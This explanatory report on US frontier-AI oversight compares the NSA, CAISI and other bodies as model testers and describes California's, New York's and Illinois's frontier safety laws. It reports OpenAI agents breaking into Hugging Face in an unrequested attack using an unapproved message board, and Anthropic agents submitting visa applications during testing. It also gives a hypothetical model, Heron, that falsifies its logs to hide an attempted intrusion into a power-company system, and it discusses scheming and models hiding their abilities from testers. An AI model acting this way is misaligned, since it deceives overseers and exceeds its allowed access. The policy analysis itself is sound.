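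The committee's July 2014 recommendations were mostly about NIST's independence from the NSA. It told NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly with outside experts and be able to reject the NSA's advice. It also asked NIST to review its duty to consult the NSA and seek changes where that duty limited its independence. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could refer a dispute upwards, possibly as far as the president, and action was frozen in the meantime. Felten thought this might have worked as an NSA veto, but a 2010 agreement had already dropped the procedure.

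NIST promised to answer comments in public, require public review of any algorithm from the NSA, and name NSA employees as authors when they helped write a standard. Kelsey doubted that such procedures would be enough to prevent another case. He put more hope in a change in NIST's culture, more in-house expertise and a different relationship with the NSA.

The parallel with AI testing is imperfect, because an evaluation measures what a model can do rather than setting what people use. A false measurement would not give the NSA a way into anyone's messages. But the NSA might have reason to keep quiet about a software flaw that a model found, or about a way around a model's safeguards, if it could use either against a foreign target. Outsiders would also find it harder to catch a mistake, because the NSA's benchmark for frontier models is classified, whereas cryptographers found the problems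 in Dual_EC_DRBG by reading the algorithm.

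## Should a civilian or a security agency evaluate frontier models?

Choosing between the NSA and CAISI as the lead tester of frontier models raises much the same problem as a 2006 encryption standard did. The NSA had the expertise to write a strong standard but may have had a reason to weaken it. NIST had no such reason, but it lacked the specialists to challenge the NSA.

### Who wants what

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. The June order was a win for both, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In August, Cairncross defended a flexible structure and argued against formal rules. Lawfare cites earlier reporting that several officials and industry figures thought he lacked the expertise to lead on such a technical subject. Their doubts are a reason to worry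 about the White House's coordination of testing, but they have little bearing on the skill of the NSA's staff.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, cares less about which agency runs the tests than about how much the tests slow companies down. He also has some influence over how the administration defines the risks. He leads the president's council of science advisers, which is to carry out a risk study for the Super Intelligence Force, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

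OpenAI wants a civilian agency, CAISI, to test frontier models. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, would strengthen CAISI as the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the White House's choice of the NSA.

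Anthropic's framework came eight days later and differs mainly in what the tester could do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares the two plans. Anthropic proposed a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests, while OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything. The FAA is a civilian agency, but the comparison is about its power to ground unsafe aircraft, so it doesn't settle which agency Anthropic would choose. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its Fable model without citing a published test that the model had failed.

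Civil-society critics mostly object to secrecy. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that Trump should have ordered a robust public standard for evaluating models. She points out that CAISI already had agreements with developers, evaluated models before deployment and worked with American allies.

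### What the security agencies can offer

The best reason to involve the NSA is probably that it employs people who break into computer systems for a living, and they are well placed to judge whether a model's attack would work on a real target. A benchmark such as ExploitBench can't measure whether an attack would get past a power company's monitoring, or whether a competent hacker would bother with it.

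But a civilian agency can borrow or hire experts from security agencies. The TRAINS Taskforce already lets evaluators from across the government join CAISI's tests, and Britain's institute has hired from the intelligence agencies. CAISI is also widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. However, its budget is only about $15 million a year, and it would struggle if several developers finished models in the same month.

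Some important questions can be answered without secret knowledge. For example, CAISI could have settled much of the June dispute over Fable by comparing it with other commercial models.

Threat intelligence is harder to borrow. Suppose a model can write a program that disables the controls of a water-treatment plant. If a foreign military already has such a program, the model adds little to that military's abilities, though it might add a great deal to a criminal gang's. The NSA might know about the military's program. An evaluator without this intelligence can still test the model, but may misjudge how much it would help each group.

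The NSA could share the intelligence with CAISI staff who hold clearances, but might be slow to, because intelligence agencies protect their sources by limiting who sees a report. CISA is in a poor position to supply it instead. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source says staff cuts have made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Two other sources say CISA played a secondary role in the response to Mythos.

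Secure facilities matter more now that models can act on their own. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face's computers in July if they had been running on a network with no physical connection to the internet. Security agencies have long experience running such networks. However, CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, as Edwards reported in May, so a civilian office can use these facilities without owning them. Isolation also limits what evaluators can learn, because they can't observe how an agent behaves on the internet if they cut it off.

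Critics concede more on secrecy than on any other point. A public benchmark could show foreign hackers which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok accepts this as a reason to classify the NSA's benchmark. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* accepts that classifying some details may be justified.

An evaluator can publish its criteria and results while keeping its test questions secret. CAISI, for example, kept PortBench's tasks private but published the scores. Biometric Update notes that the June order requires no public criteria, no unclassified summary of outcomes and no review by an outside red team. The agencies could provide all three without publishing any exploits.

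Publishing pass marks and scores would still carry some risk. A developer could adjust a model to score just below a public pass mark to avoid review, and a criminal could use published scores to choose which model to steal. These are reasons to withhold some numbers, but they don't justify withholding the whole framework, as the White House has done even though it is unclassified.

### What a civilian body can offer

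CAISI described its method in its assessment of GLM-5.2, so readers could explain why they doubted that one number could describe a model's capability. Independent specialists can't critique the NSA's benchmark in this way. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI would probably stop sharing its findings with the public if security agencies gained more control.

Hickok compares model testing with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, agencies publish criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and independent experts can examine. She also objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The congressional intelligence committees can still review classified work. But members who learn of a problem that way generally can't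 discuss it in public, and a university researcher who can't see the test can't tell them that it was badly designed.

CAISI's own record weakens the argument from openness, because it is still a civilian office and has apparently published no model assessment since July.

Developers may also trust a civilian tester more. They often give models to CAISI with the safeguards reduced or removed, and they might hesitate to do the same for an agency whose job includes breaking into computers. Analysts told the Journal that the June process could affect release plans if companies feared that national security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release.

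OpenAI's support for CAISI is weak evidence that CAISI would protect the public better. A company might prefer CAISI because it can't block a release, depends on the company's goodwill and has seldom embarrassed an American developer in public. It is also unclear how much developers distrust the NSA in practice. Several attended the August meeting on the framework, and some would like to sell their models to intelligence agencies.

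Another argument for a civilian evaluator is that foreign governments would be more likely to trust it. Hickok expects very few of them would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. CAISI, by contrast, tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July and published the result. The NSA has also shared intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades, but a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Germany would need a test result it was allowed to read.

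Hickok also warns that foreign businesses won't rely on models that someone can shut off overnight. She wrote this five days after Fable went offline on the Commerce Department's orders. Commerce is a civilian department, so putting a civilian agency in charge wouldn't by itself reassure those businesses.

The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also names biological misuse, autonomy and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). OpenAI also reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. According to Biometric Update, a secret threshold may reflect only the threats intelligence agencies care about most.

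The administration seems to accept that cyber risk is too narrow a category. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that, at its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned the science council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability.

The gap comes more from the June order than from the security agencies, since Trump could widen the benchmark or bring in the Defense Department's own biologists. Loss of control is also partly a cyber problem, and NSA specialists could have analysed how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. But working out why so many agents joined an attack nobody had requested takes a different kind of research, which METR did from outside the government.

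Hickok also raises privacy concerns, because the NSA would get early access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people. These concerns are reasonable, but getting access a month early adds little privacy risk. The NSA can buy access to commercial models after their release, and surveillance law limits what it may do with Americans' data, whichever agency tests the models.

### Conflicts of interest

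An evaluator that tests a strong model on popular software will probably discover unreported flaws. The software's maker would want to fix them at once, while the NSA might want to exploit them.

The NSA has often had to choose between reporting a software flaw and keeping it secret to exploit. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company in early 2017, after someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The thieves published the tool that April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA has also reported serious flaws promptly, including one in Windows 10 that it disclosed in January 2020.

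Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies, including the Commerce Department, decide together which flaws to disclose. The process reduces the NSA's conflict of interest, though the decisions are largely secret. The officials might also struggle to keep up if a model found hundreds of flaws in a month.

The NSA also wants to use the models itself. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency's access could include running a model inside a government system or using one to test the security of classified networks. This interest gives the NSA a reason to set a low threshold, because more models would then qualify for early access.

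The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order is ambiguous about whether the director has both jobs, but the criticism is sound if the agencies read the order that way.

Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth creates a different conflict, a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's. The evidence that this mission has distorted CAISI's work is mixed. Commerce's leaders reportedly held back CAISI's results on DeepSeek for months. CAISI's recent public assessments have also mostly found Chinese models behind American ones, a finding that suits a department that promotes American industry. One innocent explanation is that CAISI can test open-weight Chinese models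 without a developer's consent.

The Fable order is the strongest evidence that Commerce does not always put industry first. With it, Commerce imposed the harshest federal measure so far on an American AI company. But other officials seem to have pressed for the measure, so it is weaker evidence of what Commerce would do on its own.

### Political pressure on a company

Security and civilian agencies have both already acted against Anthropic. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department used export controls against it. Hickok quotes a post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that his department had kicked the company out of its building "forever". Politics has also affected CAISI, the civilian tester, as Collin Burns's removal showed.

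A security agency has one extra way to pressure a company, by citing classified evidence that the company can't see. Civilian agencies more often have to put their reasons on record, where a court can compare them with the facts, but that depends on the legal power they use. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, for example, was confidential and didn't detail the government's concern.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Experts need some protection to stay nonpartisan. A fixed term for the director, published criteria and a right of appeal would probably help developers more than moving the tests to another department.

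### Other places to put the work

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The department is civilian but maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so its laboratories already combine open science with secret work.

Their bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the evaluations and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The department would offer classified tests, using jailbreaks at least as good as those it expects attackers to use, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. It would test for signs of weaponisation, loss of control and "scheming", which the bill defines as a model deceiving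 its designers or operators.

A developer that refused to take part in the tests could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part would not have to pass. If the testers found that a model hid its abilities from them, the department would say so in its report to the developer, which could still release the model. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, however, so officials might argue that a developer hasn't taken part until the tests are finished, which could delay a release for months. The bill requires the department to report to Congress but not to the public.

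In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

A narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have the Energy Department test frontier models only for nuclear risks. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that it would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. That threshold would miss a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Still, the department is well suited to nuclear testing, because grading a model's answer about a bomb requires knowing the correct answer, which is often secret.

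The Energy Department's existing work is more modest. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a platform, built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on which utilities and others can attack a model to see how easily it leaks data or can be manipulated. The platform can help a grid operator choose a model, but it doesn't measure whether the model could help someone attack the grid. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer, so it would have commercial ties too.

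The Federation of American Scientists would keep the NSA's process and add an outside check. A federally funded research and development centre would assess the model, and the agencies would make the final decision. Universities and nonprofits run these centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, mainly for a government sponsor. The federal government already buys cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors checking a service's security before an agency authorises its use. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

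The sponsors restrict the centres' outside work, so the centres don't depend on the developers they would assess. But the ones the federation names work under Defense Department contracts, so they would probably be better at catching the NSA's technical mistakes than at resisting its wishes. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable, since the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. However, the window is only 30 days, so even one extra week would matter.

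An independent agency is the least developed idea. According to Transformer, a House bill would require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, possibly to a standalone agency still within the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal would ask the Energy Department to recommend a permanent arrangement, which might be a new agency. Such an agency might not stay independent of the president. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allows a president to remove commissioners only for specific causes.

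CAISI could also lead while security agencies carried out the classified tests, much as the system worked before the June order. CAISI would deal with the developer, the NSA would test the model's hacking ability, and the Energy Department would test its nuclear knowledge. CAISI would then publish what it could. This arrangement would use each agency's expertise, but it would fail if the NSA withheld its results or delivered them late.

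### How the designs compare

| Design | Measuring models | Setting standards | Deciding on release | Enforcing rules | Responding to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA lead, as in the June order | Strong on cyber, nothing on other risks | Partial: a secret threshold | None | None | Partial: receives voluntary reports |
| CAISI lead | Broad, but limited by its budget | Partial: public but voluntary | None | None | Partial: receives voluntary reports |
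| CAISI lead, with classified tests by security agencies | Strong across several risks, if the agencies cooperate | Partial: public criteria, secret questions | None without a new law | None without a new law | Partial: shared between agencies |
| Department of Energy, under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Potentially strong, with compulsory access to models | Weak: advises on future standards | Partial: can stop a developer that won't take part | Strong: fines of at least $1 million a day | Weak: contingency plans, but no duty to report |
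| Independent agency | Depends on staff and budget | Potentially strong | Depends on the law that creates it | Depends on the law that creates it | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Research centres as outside assessors | Strong on cyber, with a second opinion | Partial: public criteria for trusted partners | None | None | None |

Most of these designs improve measurement but leave the release decision with the officials who held it in June 2026, whichever ones could find a legal power to use. Congress could give that decision to a separate body. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm. Under such a law, CAISI or the NSA could test models without also having to decide whether to block them or shut them down.

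Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. One of his examples was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said in October that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat".

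Clayton's position complicates the choice between civilian and security control. He runs the intelligence agencies, but he has cited the risk-management methods of two civilian regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, as examples for governing AI, Hindustan Times reports. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised his task force. That would be a problem whether a security or a civilian official led the task force, because the next president could abolish it.

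### Which disagreements are about facts

It is a factual question whether the NSA's classified tests find dangers that CAISI's miss, and the two could help answer it by testing the same model separately and giving Congress both sets of results. Three other questions are also factual: whether developers would withhold models from the NSA, whether foreign governments would reject its findings, and how much a published score helps an attacker. So far, people on each side have argued from general experience of intelligence agencies or regulators, because almost nobody outside the government has seen how the NSA's process works.

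Sacks and Hickok would probably still disagree if they had all this evidence, because the choice also depends on values. Suppose a review delayed every major model by a month and prevented one serious cyberattack in ten years. Someone who worries most about losing the race with China might reject that trade, while someone who runs a hospital might gladly accept it. People's values also affect how much secrecy they think a democracy should tolerate in return for a better test.

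The disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI over blocking a release depends partly on how often a test would wrongly fail a safe model or pass a dangerous one, which evaluators could estimate. It also depends on who should bear the harm from those mistakes. If officials wrongly block a safe model, the developer and its customers lose out, while a dangerous model that is released can harm people who never chose to use it.

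## What do state laws require of frontier developers?

Federal law doesn't require developers to show their models to CAISI or follow the federal practices on AI incidents, but state law is stricter. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and let the state's attorney general sue large developers that don't.

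The states have not given themselves the power to test models or block releases. A developer could publish results showing that its model helps with weapons and release the model the same day, if its own safety plan allowed that.

### The rules that the three states share

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained such a model with investors' money but had less revenue than that would have to publish a short report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but would not need a safety plan. The act's civil penalties also apply only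 to large developers, so the attorney general couldn't seek them against the start-up for failing to report.

The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice falls outside this definition.

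Large developers must publish a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must describe how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the act doesn't set the danger thresholds. One developer could promise never to release a model that gives expert help with pathogens, while another promises only to discuss such a model with its board. Both plans could comply, but if both developers discussed such a model with their boards and then released it, only the first would break the law.

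This gives developers a reason to promise little. The act discourages them from quietly weakening a plan by requiring them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. For a small developer, the report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

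New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned the act with California's law.

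Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls California's and New York's requirements for safety plans and transparency reports identical, though the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its safety plan, while the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York officials could use those words to reject a vague plan that California would accept.

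Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It copies most of California's definitions and adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states has an equivalent audit requirement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
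|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Disclosure | Report with each new model; regular summaries of internal risk assessments to the state | Same, plus a company disclosure statement every two years | Same as California, plus a yearly company disclosure statement |
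| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Audits | Not required | Not required | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the act | For the same staff, plus wider protection under the general whistleblower law |
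| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

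In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the cost of oversight. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and neither act gives officials grounds to refuse one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford.

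California's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that New York dropped whistleblower protections and audits from earlier drafts of its law and lowered the fines.

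### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model that is good at finding software flaws, is above every threshold and sells the model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 February 2027, the developer discovers that Heron, while working as a coding agent inside the company, falsified its activity logs to hide an attempt to break into a power company's control system, though nobody was hurt.

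The three states count the same four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". Three kinds require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Heron's false logs would probably qualify as the fourth kind.

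The developer then has these deadlines:

| Deadline | Who must hear about it |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 February, 9 a.m., but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| Thursday 11 February, 9 a.m. | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 11 February, 9 a.m. | Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois attorney general |
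| Tuesday 23 February | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Each state requires much the same information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company could write one document by Thursday and send it to all four recipients. But it would still have to file with each state, because no state's law treats a report made only to another state as sufficient.

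In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start before the developer confirms an incident, once it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If an engineer found the false logs at 5 p.m. on Friday and the company's lawyers confirmed the incident on Monday morning, officials could argue that both reports were due at 5 p.m. that Monday.

Federal reporting could eventually replace some of the reporting these states require. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to their own or stricter. A developer could then choose to comply with the state's reporting rule by meeting the federal standard, though New York would still require a copy of the report. Illinois has a similar provision, but only for federal standards that also require independent audits. A new federal reporting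 rule without an audit requirement might therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

Because guidance qualifies, California or New York could designate even voluntary federal practices, such as those CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued in October, if they were strict enough. A developer that opted in and then failed to follow them would violate state law, even though the practices would remain voluntary under federal law.

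If Heron's developer had no earlier violations and missed all three deadlines, the penalties could total $3 million. That is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they might worry more about publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine. Without a lawsuit, the public might never hear of the incident, because all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

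### Enforcement so far

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that the act's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

Most of the problem comes from the definitions. The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. The definition about deception comes closest to fitting, because the agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased a catastrophic risk, and breaking out of a badly isolated test might not prove either.

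In August, OpenAI asked California to close the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this request with the company's earlier opposition to the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. With either change, the state could act without waiting for injuries.

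California then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents.

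These claims rest on general law that applies to all businesses. SB 53 could still matter in a case like this, because a large developer violates it by breaking its own safety plan or misleading the public about it, even if no critical safety incident has occurred. A breach might be hard to prove if the plan contained few specific commitments about how the company would isolate its tests.

Bonta had been preparing for AI cases since at least February. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports on a Reuters interview in which he described a programme to build AI expertise in his office. He was also investigating xAI after its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of adults and possibly children. xAI said in January that it had introduced measures to block such requests. Bonta replied that stopping did not excuse what the company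 had already done.

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 itself. New York and Illinois can't yet enforce their laws, so nobody has tested in court how much detail a safety plan needs or when a suspicion becomes a reportable incident.

### Who may audit a developer

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its safety plan and made the required disclosures, but won't necessarily test the model. A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass an audit by following it, though the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

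The auditor gets unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises, without taking notes. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state. These are reasonable protections, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

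On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the auditors themselves. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law creates independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems and must have suitable expertise. According to CIO Dive, these organizations can check whether a system complies with state law.

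An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and stricter safety standards, register auditors and remove bad ones. The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to an existing agency instead and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), the minimum standards in an earlier version of the bill would have applied to AI audits carried out under any state statute. If the final version works the same way, California could later add an audit requirement to SB 53 without writing new rules for auditors.

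The governor's office calls the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to the journalist Richard Ramos. Illinois had passed its audit requirement two months earlier, but it has no registry of approved auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, while California will have a list of registered auditors that no frontier law requires them to use. A developer could hire an auditor from the California list for its Illinois audit if the auditor also met Illinois's tests of competence and independence.

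Utah might have joined these states had it passed HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill on safety protocols and incident reports. The White House called the bill "unfixable" before it died in the state senate, Broadband Breakfast reported. White House pressure may have helped stop the bill even without a federal law to override it.

### State laws on other parts of AI

Bills to override state AI laws may also reach many that have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation online about the data used to train any generative AI system released since 2022 and available to Californians. This applies to a small company's image generator as well as to a frontier model. A musician could use the documentation to find out whether a developer had trained on music, but it wouldn't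 show whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

Another California law, SB 942, aims to help people recognise synthetic content. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed information in the images, video and audio their systems produce, marking them as synthetic, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The marking requirement would not apply to a model that produced only text, even if it were excellent at hacking.

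Connecticut's SB 5 belongs to a wider group of laws on how people use AI. ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the uses that states were trying to regulate. Colorado's AI law, which opponents have challenged in court, also concerns uses of AI. Such a law could cover an employer that buys a model to sort job applications, even if the employer has never trained a model. A frontier developer could avoid the same rule by not offering a service that sorts applications.

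A single company may have to follow all of these rules. If OpenAI sells a chatbot to teenagers, generates images and trains a frontier model, different rules apply to each activity. That would also be true if Congress had written all the rules.

### How much of a patchwork is it?

Critics of state regulation often cite the number of bills. When Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, the White House complained of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. The trade group CCIA counts 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, Broadband Breakfast reported. Most of the bills never became law, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of an AI bill.

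At most two of those 131 laws were comprehensive safety laws for frontier developers: SB 53 and the original RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the third state to pass such a law, and Illinois did so only in 2026. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in a single year, but SB 53 contains the main duties for frontier developers.

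Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state frontier laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same main elements in all three laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

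The laws' texts support Davis Wright Tremaine's reading. The states use the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incidents. Hochul sought amendments to bring New York's law closer to California's, and the Daily Herald reports that Pritzker wanted the Illinois law to help build a national framework in the absence of a federal one. California and Illinois also stop cities from writing their own frontier AI rules, so the rules don't vary from city to city within either state.

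The three statutes don't seem to force a developer to break one state's law in order to obey another's. For example, none requires it to publish information that another orders it to keep secret. A developer can write one detailed safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours everywhere and commission the Illinois audit. It still faces some duplication, because it has to deal with separate reporting systems, two disclosure statements and possibly three attorneys general.

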